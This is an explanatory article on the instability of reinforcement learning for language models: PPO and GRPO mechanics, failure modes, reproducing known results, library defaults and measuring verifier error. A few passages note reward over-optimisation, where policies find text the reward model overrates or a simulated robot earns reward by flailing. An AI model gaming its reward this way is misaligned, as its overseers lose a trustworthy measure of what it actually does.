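# Why reinforcement learning on language models is hard to make reliable

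## How the training loop works and what counts as a failed run

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own output. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text through pre-training on a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL then pushes the model towards answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct.

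The reinforcement learning (RL) stage now takes a lot of compute, and it is still hard to make reliable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the RL stage of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 100,000 GPU-hours, and they call the methodology for scaling such training "more art than science". A run can stall, or improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse. A second team can also follow the published recipe and get a different result. The cause may be as small as a coefficient, a software default or a rounding difference, so this section goes through the training loop step by step.

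### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. It gives a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. At each step, the software picks a batch of prompts and the policy writes responses, called *rollouts*. A scoring model or program gives each rollout a reward, and the trainer converts the reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than some baseline. The optimiser then changes $\theta$ to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the changed policy writes the rollouts for the next step.

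*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives typical settings. Its 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 144,000 mathematics questions. For each question, the policy generated 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and a second network scored them. The optimiser then made a single update at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ before the policy generated a new set.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters, the *policy gradient*:

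$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

For a language model, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before position $t$, $a_t$ is the token the policy chose there, $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of that choice, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the chosen token fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The raw reward could replace $\hat A_t$, but the gradient estimate would then have high variance. Subtracting a baseline can reduce that variance without changing the expected gradient, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains.

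### Why the loop is less stable than supervised training

*DeepSeekMath* fits supervised fine-tuning into the same formula with two changes. Every token has a coefficient of 1 instead of an advantage, and the text comes from a fixed dataset. The fixed dataset matters most for stability. If a bad update damages the model during supervised training, the next batch is unaffected, and its gradient pulls the model back. In RL, the damaged policy generates the next batch. If the update made the policy prone to rambling, the batch will be full of rambling answers, and the good answers it has almost stopped producing won't be there to be rewarded.

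Freezing the data would remove this problem, but it can make the trained model worse. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers: sampling them once from the starting model, or continuing to sample from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training. Later, once the model had moved away from its starting point, the version with fresh samples was clearly ahead on both benchmarks. Sampling from the changing model therefore contributes to RL's gains as well as its fragility, so the standard algorithms keep doing it and try to limit how far the policy can move.

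### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Writing rollouts is costly, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps with the plain policy gradient often lead to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), tracks the *importance ratio*, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that sampled it:

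$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

PPO then maximises a clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint, where $\epsilon$ is the *clip range*. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token had probability 0.50 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.60, and past that point the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the gradient stops once the probability falls below 0.40. The minimum keeps the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so a token with positive advantage whose probability has dropped to 0.30 still has a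 gradient that raises it.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. But clipping constrains updates less reliably than that gap suggests. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that every ratio equals 1 at the first update on a new batch, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. The size of that update depends on the optimiser and its learning rate. In the paper's experiments, the largest ratio consistently exceeded the bound during training. In a run like DeepSeekMath's, with one update per batch, clipping never takes effect, assuming that the sampling and training software compute the same old probabilities.

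PPO normally takes its advantages from a second network, the value network $V$, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in the text. The usual recipe is generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between rewards received and the value network's predictions. At $\gamma=\lambda=1$ the advantage is the total reward from that token on, minus the value network's prediction. The value network is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token.

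*DeepSeekMath* therefore dropped it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If $r_1,\dots,r_G$ are the rewards, $\bar r$ is their mean and $\text{std}(r)$ is their standard deviation, every token of response $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem and two are right, with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right response (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, so the positive and negative weights balance across the group. If all eight responses were right, or all wrong, every numerator would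 be zero and the reward on that prompt would not change the policy.

The formula does not specify whether to divide by $G$ or $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation. A library that divides by $G-1$, which is 7 here, gets a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

If the scorer marks one of the six wrong responses in the same group as right, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. That response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while the advantage of each of the two right responses falls from +1.73 to +1.29. The update now makes a wrong answer more likely, and the next batch will probably contain more like it.

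GRPO puts these advantages into the clipped objective and subtracts a penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\left(L_{i,t}-\beta K_{i,t}\right)\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts and their sampled groups. Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th response and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. $L_{i,t}$ is the clipped term from PPO's objective (the minimum) for the response's $t$-th token, with $\hat A_i$ as the advantage and $\rho_{i,t}$ as the token's importance ratio. $K_{i,t}$ measures how far the policy differs at that token from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the SFT checkpoint from which RL began. The reference policy is used to limit how far the policy drifts over thousands of small updates, while $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every batch and is used to limit each single update.

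The penalty is easiest to read in the overall objective that it creates, for a prompt $x$ from the training set $\mathcal D$ and a response $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, a token whose probability has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 incurs a penalty of $0.1\times\ln 2$, or about 0.07 of reward. Implementations differ over whether to subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, and over how to estimate the divergence from samples. Khatri and colleagues leave the penalty out of their baseline, in line with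 several other large-scale training reports.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons. People see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, $y_w$, over the worse, $y_l$. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is the one people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, ran PPO against such a model. It charged a KL penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation, meaning that the policy finds text which the reward model overrates.

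Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that checks an answer or a constraint. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the RLHF objective and gave a fixed reward if the response was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most current RLVR systems use GRPO. Neither requires the other, since *Tulu 3* used PPO with its verifier and *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a reward model.

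RLHF with PPO has to coordinate four models: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference. RLVR with GRPO and no KL penalty needs only the policy and a checking program. RLVR also avoids the errors of a network that predicts what people would prefer, but its rewards can still be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that real verifiers reject some correct answers (false negatives) and accept some incorrect ones (false positives).

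### Four ways a run can fail

*Collapse* is a sharp fall in reward or held-out accuracy from which the run does not recover. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) contains an unusually clean example. A 30-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics with a plain policy gradient, improved until about step 280. Its training reward then dropped from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. In a second run, the only difference was that the sampling and training software computed identical token probabilities. Its reward rose to 0.753 and its AIME score to 0.534. Most collapses have no such comparison run, and bad hyperparameters, a badly specified reward and numerical disagreement between the sampling and training software can all produce the same falling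 curve.

A collapse can also take a long time to recognize. In a smaller GRPO run from the same work, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then fell to nearly zero after about step 1,665.

A *plateau* is harder to define, because every run flattens eventually. Khatri and colleagues fit held-out pass rate to an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

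where $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ the rate at the start, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and $B$ the steepness. With $B=1$, a run has 75% of its eventual gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at nine times, so a curve can look flat while it is still slowly rising. A plateau counts as a failure when the ceiling lies below what the same model could reach on the same data with other settings. That does happen: several well-known recipes levelled off at different ceilings in their comparison, with their own the highest at 0.61, and some methods that looked better at small budgets came out worse at large ones. The ceilings are extrapolations, but longer runs of the stable recipes stayed close to the fitted curves.

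A run also counts as failed if its *reward rises while held-out accuracy falls* or, in RLHF, while people's opinion of the responses fails to improve. The training curves don't reveal this failure. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model with standard PPO. The loss converged smoothly and the reward went up, but judgements by people and by GPT-4 did not improve. The policy had settled on patterns to which the reward model gave abnormally high scores, and its responses had grown longer and more predictable. In RLVR, reward and held-out accuracy can also diverge because training passes over the same prompts many times. Khatri and colleagues guard against this by keeping 1,000 prompts out of training and sampling 16 answers to each every 100 steps.

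The last failure may not be visible within the run. The curve and held-out accuracy both rise, but the result does not repeat when someone changes the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) or reimplements the method. Researchers had documented this failure before anyone applied RL to large language models.

### The same trouble in simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) worked with small networks that control simulated robots. They ran Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, ten times on a running task called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will always look lopsided,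 so the p-value is better taken as an illustration than as an error rate. The result is still alarming, because a reader who saw the two curves labelled as different methods would have concluded that one method was better. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep RL papers in Henderson and colleagues' review, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

Baselines were just as unreliable. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters, and the implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. A new method could therefore appear to beat TRPO if it were compared with a weak implementation. In a swimming task from the same experiments, an agent could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, an early case of reward without the intended behaviour.

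Engstrom and colleagues studied which parts of an implementation account for its performance. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the original paper barely described or left out, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, a special initialisation of the network weights and a learning rate that decays over time. They built PPO without these additions and TRPO with them, then trained at least 80 agents for each estimate.

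| Average reward, from Engstrom and colleagues | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, switching between PPO and TRPO without changing the additions to the surrounding code moved the score by at most 242 points, while changing only the additions moved it by up to 557. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat standard PPO. Comparing ordinary PPO with ordinary TRPO would therefore have made PPO's clipped objective seem responsible for gains that came largely from the surrounding code.

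Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clip and kept the additions. This version roughly matched PPO on Humanoid and trailed it by 13% on Walker2d, far from the score of −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues had measured without clipping. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues varied only the clip and the penalty, whereas Engstrom and colleagues also searched for good settings for the unclipped version. They ended up with policy learning rates between 13% and 20% of PPO's, which suggests that small enough steps do much of what the clip does.

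Reinforcement learning on language models inherited both problems. Findings about the code do not always carry over from simulated robots to language models. Reward scaling was among the additions that mattered for the robots, but when Zheng and colleagues tried it on a language model, PPO failed in the same way with or without it. Training many agents to get reliable statistics also takes far more compute now. Engstrom and colleagues could train 80 agents for each number they reported because their networks had two layers of 64 units. Single runs in the study by Khatri and colleagues, on a model with 8 billion parameters, took up to 16,000 GPU-hours. Five seeds of a run that size would take 80,000 GPU-hours, about a fifth of the total for the entire study.

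## Starting from an implementation that matches a known result

The three TRPO implementations that Henderson and colleagues compared all ran without errors, yet one scored more than nine times as much as another. When a team sets up RL for a language model, the code will likewise probably run and the reward will probably rise, whether or not the pipeline is correct. The most direct check is to repeat an experiment with published curves, using the same data and settings, before changing anything. If the curves match, the team has better grounds for attributing later differences to its own changes; otherwise, it knows there is a fault to look for.

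### Reproducing OpenAI's summarisation result

*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) is a good result to match when implementing RLHF. It applied RLHF with PPO to summaries of Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) and documented 25 implementation details. They chose summarisation because short outputs make training quick and because bad summaries, which leave out the main points or make things up, are easy to recognise.

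Huang and colleagues used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran four seeds at each size. Supervised fine-tuning made one pass through 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, and reward model training made one pass through 92,858 comparisons. PPO then generated a million summaries, which took about 8.6 passes through the same posts. Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a learning rate separately at each stage, whereas Huang and colleagues used $3\times10^{-6}$ for all three stages and all three sizes, with no search. This makes the work easy to repeat, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the learning rate.

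Huang and colleagues reproduced the improvement in quality with model size. Their three reward models, from smallest to largest, had accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% on held-out comparisons. The GPT-3.5 judge chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. They did not reproduce OpenAI's exact numbers, and couldn't have, because they used different base models, a different learning rate and a language model as judge, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used human judges. Length also partly explains the judge's choices, since PPO made the summaries longer and longer summaries won more often. PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length.

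The 1-billion-parameter runs went less well. In two of the four, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. With the KL coefficient at 0.05, the resulting penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that, so both runs ended with a higher total reward than the others. Even so, the judge preferred their output to the human-written summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy wrote whole sentences with no spaces between the words. A poor reward model is one possible reason, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the smallest reward models on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the larger two. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two runs at that size didn't fail.

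Huang and colleagues released the checkpoints and training logs for every stage and seed, which is the most useful part of this work for someone checking a new implementation. A team can compare its fine-tuning loss first, then its reward model's accuracy, and then its PPO curves to narrow down where a fault lies. Reward-model accuracy is a sensitive test. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across the four seeds, so a copy that scores 60% instead of 62.8% probably has a bug. The comparison has to use the whole validation set, because the same model's accuracy ranged from 51% to 77% between batches of annotations. PPO is a much less reliable test at this size, because if two of four correct runs went wrong, one bad run is only weak evidence of a bug.

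The horizontal axes also have to match. A million summaries in batches of 512 make 1,953 batches, and PPO reused each batch for four updates, for a total of about 7,800. "Step 2,000" could therefore mean the end of the run if each step is a batch, or a quarter of the way through if each step is an update.

### What the details do

Many of the details concern the end of the summary. Sequences in a batch must have equal length, so the software extends the short ones with padding tokens and excludes those tokens from the loss. Many scripts use the end-of-text token as padding. The loss then excludes the real end-of-text token too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

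The reward model also depends on the end-of-text token. It produces a score at every position, but its training loss applies only to the score at the end. In one example, the scores at the last five positions are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, and only the 0.65 is valid. The code finds the valid score by searching for the first padding token and stepping back one position. If padding and end-of-text were the same token, the search would stop at the end-of-text token and return the score before it, 0.24. The code would not crash, and the reward curve might still look reasonable.

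A length limit can cause similar trouble. The human-written summaries in the fine-tuning data have at most 53 tokens, but summaries in the comparison data run to 169. Applying the 53-token limit to both datasets would cut off the end of the longer summaries, including the token at which the reward model gives its score. For long posts, Huang and colleagues remove whole paragraphs from the end until the prompt fits into 512 tokens, rather than cutting mid-sentence. They also end the prompt with "TL;DR:" and no trailing space, then start every summary with a space, because a stray space changes how the tokeniser splits the text.

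During PPO, the policy always generates 53 tokens, and the software discards everything after the first end-of-text token. A summary without that token has no valid score, so it receives −1, which encourages the policy to end its summaries within the limit. Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model and from earlier OpenAI work.

Whether a score of −1 penalizes a summary that runs past the length limit depends on the other scores. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the loss, and a trained reward model's scores can have any average. The reproduction follows Stiennon and colleagues in shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0. Even after this shift, a finished summary can score below −1. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.42 to one from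 the smallest SFT model, so under that reward model the policy would have scored higher on that post by running past the limit.

PPO's value network starts as a copy of the reward model. Earlier work found that this improves the first gradients. At first, the value network's outputs in the middle of a summary are mostly the same invalid negative numbers, but training turns them into predictions of the reward still to come. The reward model's last layer starts from random weights, and the published description of their spread is ambiguous. Stiennon and colleagues printed it as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the network, but their code uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two agree if the printed number is a variance. A reader who took it for a standard deviation would start with weights about 45 times too small at a width of 2,048.

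Dropout has to be disabled because it switches off random parts of the network on each pass, so two passes over the same text give different probabilities. A token might have probability 0.50 on one pass and 0.42 on the next, so PPO would compute an importance ratio of 0.84 before any learning had happened. The same noise would affect the KL estimate.

Another easily missed setting is the constant $\epsilon$ in the AdamW optimiser (unrelated to the clip range, which has the same symbol). AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus $\epsilon$. Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, but the default in PyTorch, the software usually used for this training, is $10^{-8}$. If a parameter's gradient stays near $10^{-6}$, its updates are about 9% of the full step size with the larger constant and 99% with the smaller one. Two teams could therefore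 report the same learning rate but, because their values of $\epsilon$ differ, update some parameters at very different speeds.

Advantage whitening subtracts the mean from the advantages in a batch and divides by their standard deviation, so the size of an update depends less on the scale of the reward model. Reward whitening does much the same to the rewards but then adds their original mean back. Huang and colleagues trained with and without reward whitening, the only PPO detail they tested this way. With it, the summaries were shorter and won less often, but at equal length the two versions did about equally well. They give reasons for their other choices but don't compare them with alternatives, so we know that the combination works but not which parts are necessary.

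### PPO-max, an earlier recipe

A year earlier, Zheng and colleagues tested some of these choices individually. After standard PPO failed on their dialogue model, they tried the common remedies to see which helped.

Reward and loss had both looked healthy in the failed run, so they first needed other signals to watch. They compared good and bad runs and chose three: response length, KL divergence from the SFT model, and perplexity, which falls as the policy's text becomes more predictable.

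Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range steadied training for a while, but the same drift appeared later. Only a penalty on the KL divergence or a bonus for entropy (the spread of the policy's next-token probabilities) kept long runs stable. The entropy bonus was very sensitive to its coefficient and implementation, so they chose a KL penalty on every token. They also found that a policy with no supervised fine-tuning failed under PPO. A reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass over the data, but PPO did poorly when they started from it, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

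| Choice | Huang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening or normalising rewards | Compared with and without | Compared at several clip thresholds |
| Normalising advantages | Listed | Compared, with clipping; similar effect to clipping rewards |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.05 | Listed | Compared; stable for longer |
| Value network copied from the reward model | Listed | Compared; a copy of the SFT model ended up similar |
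| Separate padding token | Listed | – |
| −1 for unfinished responses | Listed | – |
| Dropout off | Listed | – |
| AdamW constant of $10^{-5}$ | Listed | – |

Zheng and colleagues called the resulting recipe PPO-max. It normalises and clips rewards using a running mean and variance, adds the KL penalty, trains the value network before PPO begins, clips both the gradient and the value loss, keeps few old samples, and mixes in pre-training loss to protect the model's language skills. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that test for harmful answers, people preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%. On prompts that test for helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. Zheng and colleagues caution that they tuned for stability rather than final quality.

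Huang and colleagues list neither a pre-trained value network nor the pre-training loss, and their larger models trained well, so the complete recipe isn't necessary for 53-token summaries. Copying a stabilising setting also doesn't guarantee stability. A coefficient of 0.05 steadied Zheng and colleagues' training, but two of the small Pythia models stopped using spaces when trained with the same value.

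### Defaults in current training libraries

Most teams no longer need to write such a pipeline, because they can install a library such as TRL, verl or OpenRLHF and get many of these choices as defaults. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular training and evaluation repositories, each at a fixed version, and catalogued places where two codebases treat the same thing differently. They took most of their training examples from other people's papers and bug reports, and did not rerun them.

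According to this catalogue, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF differ silently in three defaults: whether to drop groups in which every response got the same reward, whether to average the loss over tokens or over responses, and whether the clip range has separate upper and lower limits. Masters and colleagues count five incompatible variants of GRPO even within one TRL configuration file. Four are ways of averaging the loss, and the fifth is a switch between computing the importance ratio per token and per response. Saying that a model was trained with GRPO therefore doesn't specify the update, even if the reader knows which library the team used.

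Libraries also differ in how they handle a reward function that fails. In Verifiers, a library from Prime Intellect, an exception in the reward function becomes a reward of 0, which is included in the group average. Suppose two of eight responses in a group are right, and the checker crashes on one of them. With the group mean as baseline, that answer should have had an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. It gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 instead, so the update makes a right answer less likely because of a software error. TRL records a missing reward as "not a number" and skips it when adding up the scores from several reward functions. If there is only one reward function, the total is again 0. None of the 50 repositories reports the number of failed rollouts next to its headline score. In one verl bug report that the catalogue cites, the sampling software returned empty strings and training continued.

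### Training on tokens the policy never sampled

A bug report on verl describes a fault in training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on long conversations. Before training on a conversation, the software converted its text back into tokens and inserted an empty pair of reasoning tags into the model's turns. These tags had not been there during sampling. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, they shifted the mask that marks the model's own words by tens of tokens, so the trainer assigned credit to the wrong positions. Six users independently reproduced the fault.

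Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) traces the likely source to one line in Qwen3's chat template, the script that turns a list of messages into a single text. The template adds the empty tags to a model's turn only when that turn is the last in the list. When a tool's result arrives, the turn is no longer last, and the tags disappear from text that the software has already processed. The fix is to make the template always add the tags.

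Even with a perfect template, converting decoded text back into tokens can change them, because several token sequences can spell the same text. The policy may have produced "hello" as "he" followed by "llo", but a tokeniser will encode the whole word as a single token. The gradient then applies to a token the policy never sampled. To prevent this, Hugging Face recommends keeping the sampled tokens in one running list and never re-tokenising decoded text. The software may decode a copy to check for tool calls, but it adds only the tool's reply to the list.

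This method needs a template that doesn't change earlier text when a tool's reply is added. A twelve-line script can check this by formatting a dummy conversation with and without the reply and comparing the beginnings. Of the 19 model families that Hugging Face tested, only the original Qwen3 failed. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a built-in check that can be strict, ignore some differences, or be turned off, and recommends turning it off only after establishing that the differences are harmless.

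Agents that shorten their own history remain a problem. Some coding agents replace dozens of past turns with a summary when their context window fills up, which produces a conversation the policy never sampled. The workaround is to treat everything up to and including the last summary as a fixed prompt and train only on the tokens after it, which may be a few hundred out of tens of thousands.

Reproducing the summarisation result would not catch any of this, because each of its training examples has one prompt and one response. A team that plans to train an agent also needs to reproduce a known result that involves tools and several turns.

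### A change of version

A pipeline that matches a known result may stop matching it after a library upgrade. Many RL pipelines use the vLLM library to generate rollouts. Masters and colleagues cite an OpenRLHF bug report in which the reward curves of runs with the same seed diverged between vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3.

The cause of such a change can be hard to find. In a thread on vLLM's forum, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user reported worse training after an upgrade. One suggested explanation was that the new version computed token probabilities later in the sampling process. The user moved the calculation back and the reward curve did not change, which counts against that explanation.

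A reference run makes errors easier to find. *vLLM V0 to V1* describes moving from the old vLLM engine to the new one, using a run on the old engine as the reference. The first attempt on the new engine produced a clearly different reward curve. The final version, which computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, tracked the old curve.

Before attributing a change in results to an upgrade, a team should also run the old version twice, since two runs with the same seed can differ even when the code is unchanged. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* describes a mode in which two runs with the same configuration match bit for bit. The mode works only for single-turn rollouts, and it typically reduces throughput by 10–30% without a reward model and by more with one. verl's documentation recommends it for debugging and research rather than for production training.

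### What to record before the first run

A team should save the complete configuration after the library has filled in the defaults, together with the settings below, and keep them all fixed until the known curve reappears. The launch command alone omits those defaults, and a later version of the library can change them without raising an error. The command may also fail in a later version. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* notes, for example, that version 0.10.2 no longer accepts the old names of its command-line options.

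| Part of the run | Settings to pin and record |
|---|---|
| Software | Exact versions of the training library, sampling library, PyTorch and GPU drivers; any local patches |
| Models | Exact checkpoints for the policy, reference policy, reward model and value network; how new layers start |
| Text handling | Tokeniser and chat template; padding and end-of-text tokens; padding side; truncation rule; length limits |
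| Data | Dataset version, filters, order, number of passes |
| Sampling | Temperature and other sampling limits, responses per prompt, how old a sample may be |
| Reward | Position of the score, offset, scaling and clipping; value given to unfinished responses, crashes and timeouts; how often each occurs |
| Loss | Name of the variant, averaging rule, both clip limits, per-token or per-response ratio, treatment of groups with equal rewards; KL coefficient, estimator and placement |
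| Optimiser | Learning rate and schedule for each network, AdamW constants, gradient clipping, batch size, updates per batch, dropout |
| Numerical precision | Number format in the sampling engine, the training engine and the last layer |
| Randomness | Seeds for data, sampling and training; Python's hash seed, which must be set before the program starts |
| Evaluation | Held-out prompts, sampling settings, and the judge's exact version and instructions |

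## Measuring how often the reward is wrong

A pipeline can match a published curve and still reward the wrong responses, because the published run may have used the same faulty checker. The reward therefore needs its own test before training starts. For a checker that passes or fails each response, this test should estimate the *false-positive rate* (FPR), which is the share of wrong responses the checker accepts, and the *false-negative rate* (FNR), which is the share of right responses it rejects.

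### Labelling a sample

The audit starts with responses from the policy that is about to be trained, sampled on the training prompts with the training settings. A person or a model other than the checker then decides which responses are right. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to judge whether each one matched the reference answer. To test GPT-4o's labels, two people independently judged 1,000 responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93.

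A panel of models is a poor substitute for that human check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites one study in which nine judges made such similar mistakes that their votes were worth about two independent ones. Comparing responses with the reference answer also misses errors in the reference itself. According to the survey, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong, so the labeller should solve some of the problems from scratch.

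Labeling one response to each of many prompts is better than labeling many responses to a few. The survey reports a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt. At that correlation, the eight responses carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Sampling accepted and rejected responses separately helps an auditor find rare errors, but the results need reweighting. Suppose a checker accepts 3,000 of 10,000 responses, and the auditor labels 300 accepted and 300 rejected ones. Six of the accepted responses are wrong (2%), and 30 of the rejected responses are right (10%). Scaled to all 10,000 responses, these rates give about 60 false positives, 2,940 correct acceptances, 700 false negatives and 6,300 correct rejections. The false negative rate is therefore 700/3,640, or 19%, almost twice the 10% error rate among rejected responses. The false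 positive rate is 60/6,360, or 0.9%.

One audit in the survey found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were right. Later papers have quoted this as a false-negative rate, but a false-negative rate is the share of right responses that were rejected. Small samples also make error rates uncertain. For example, 30 errors in 300 labels are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 14%.

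### Looking for clusters

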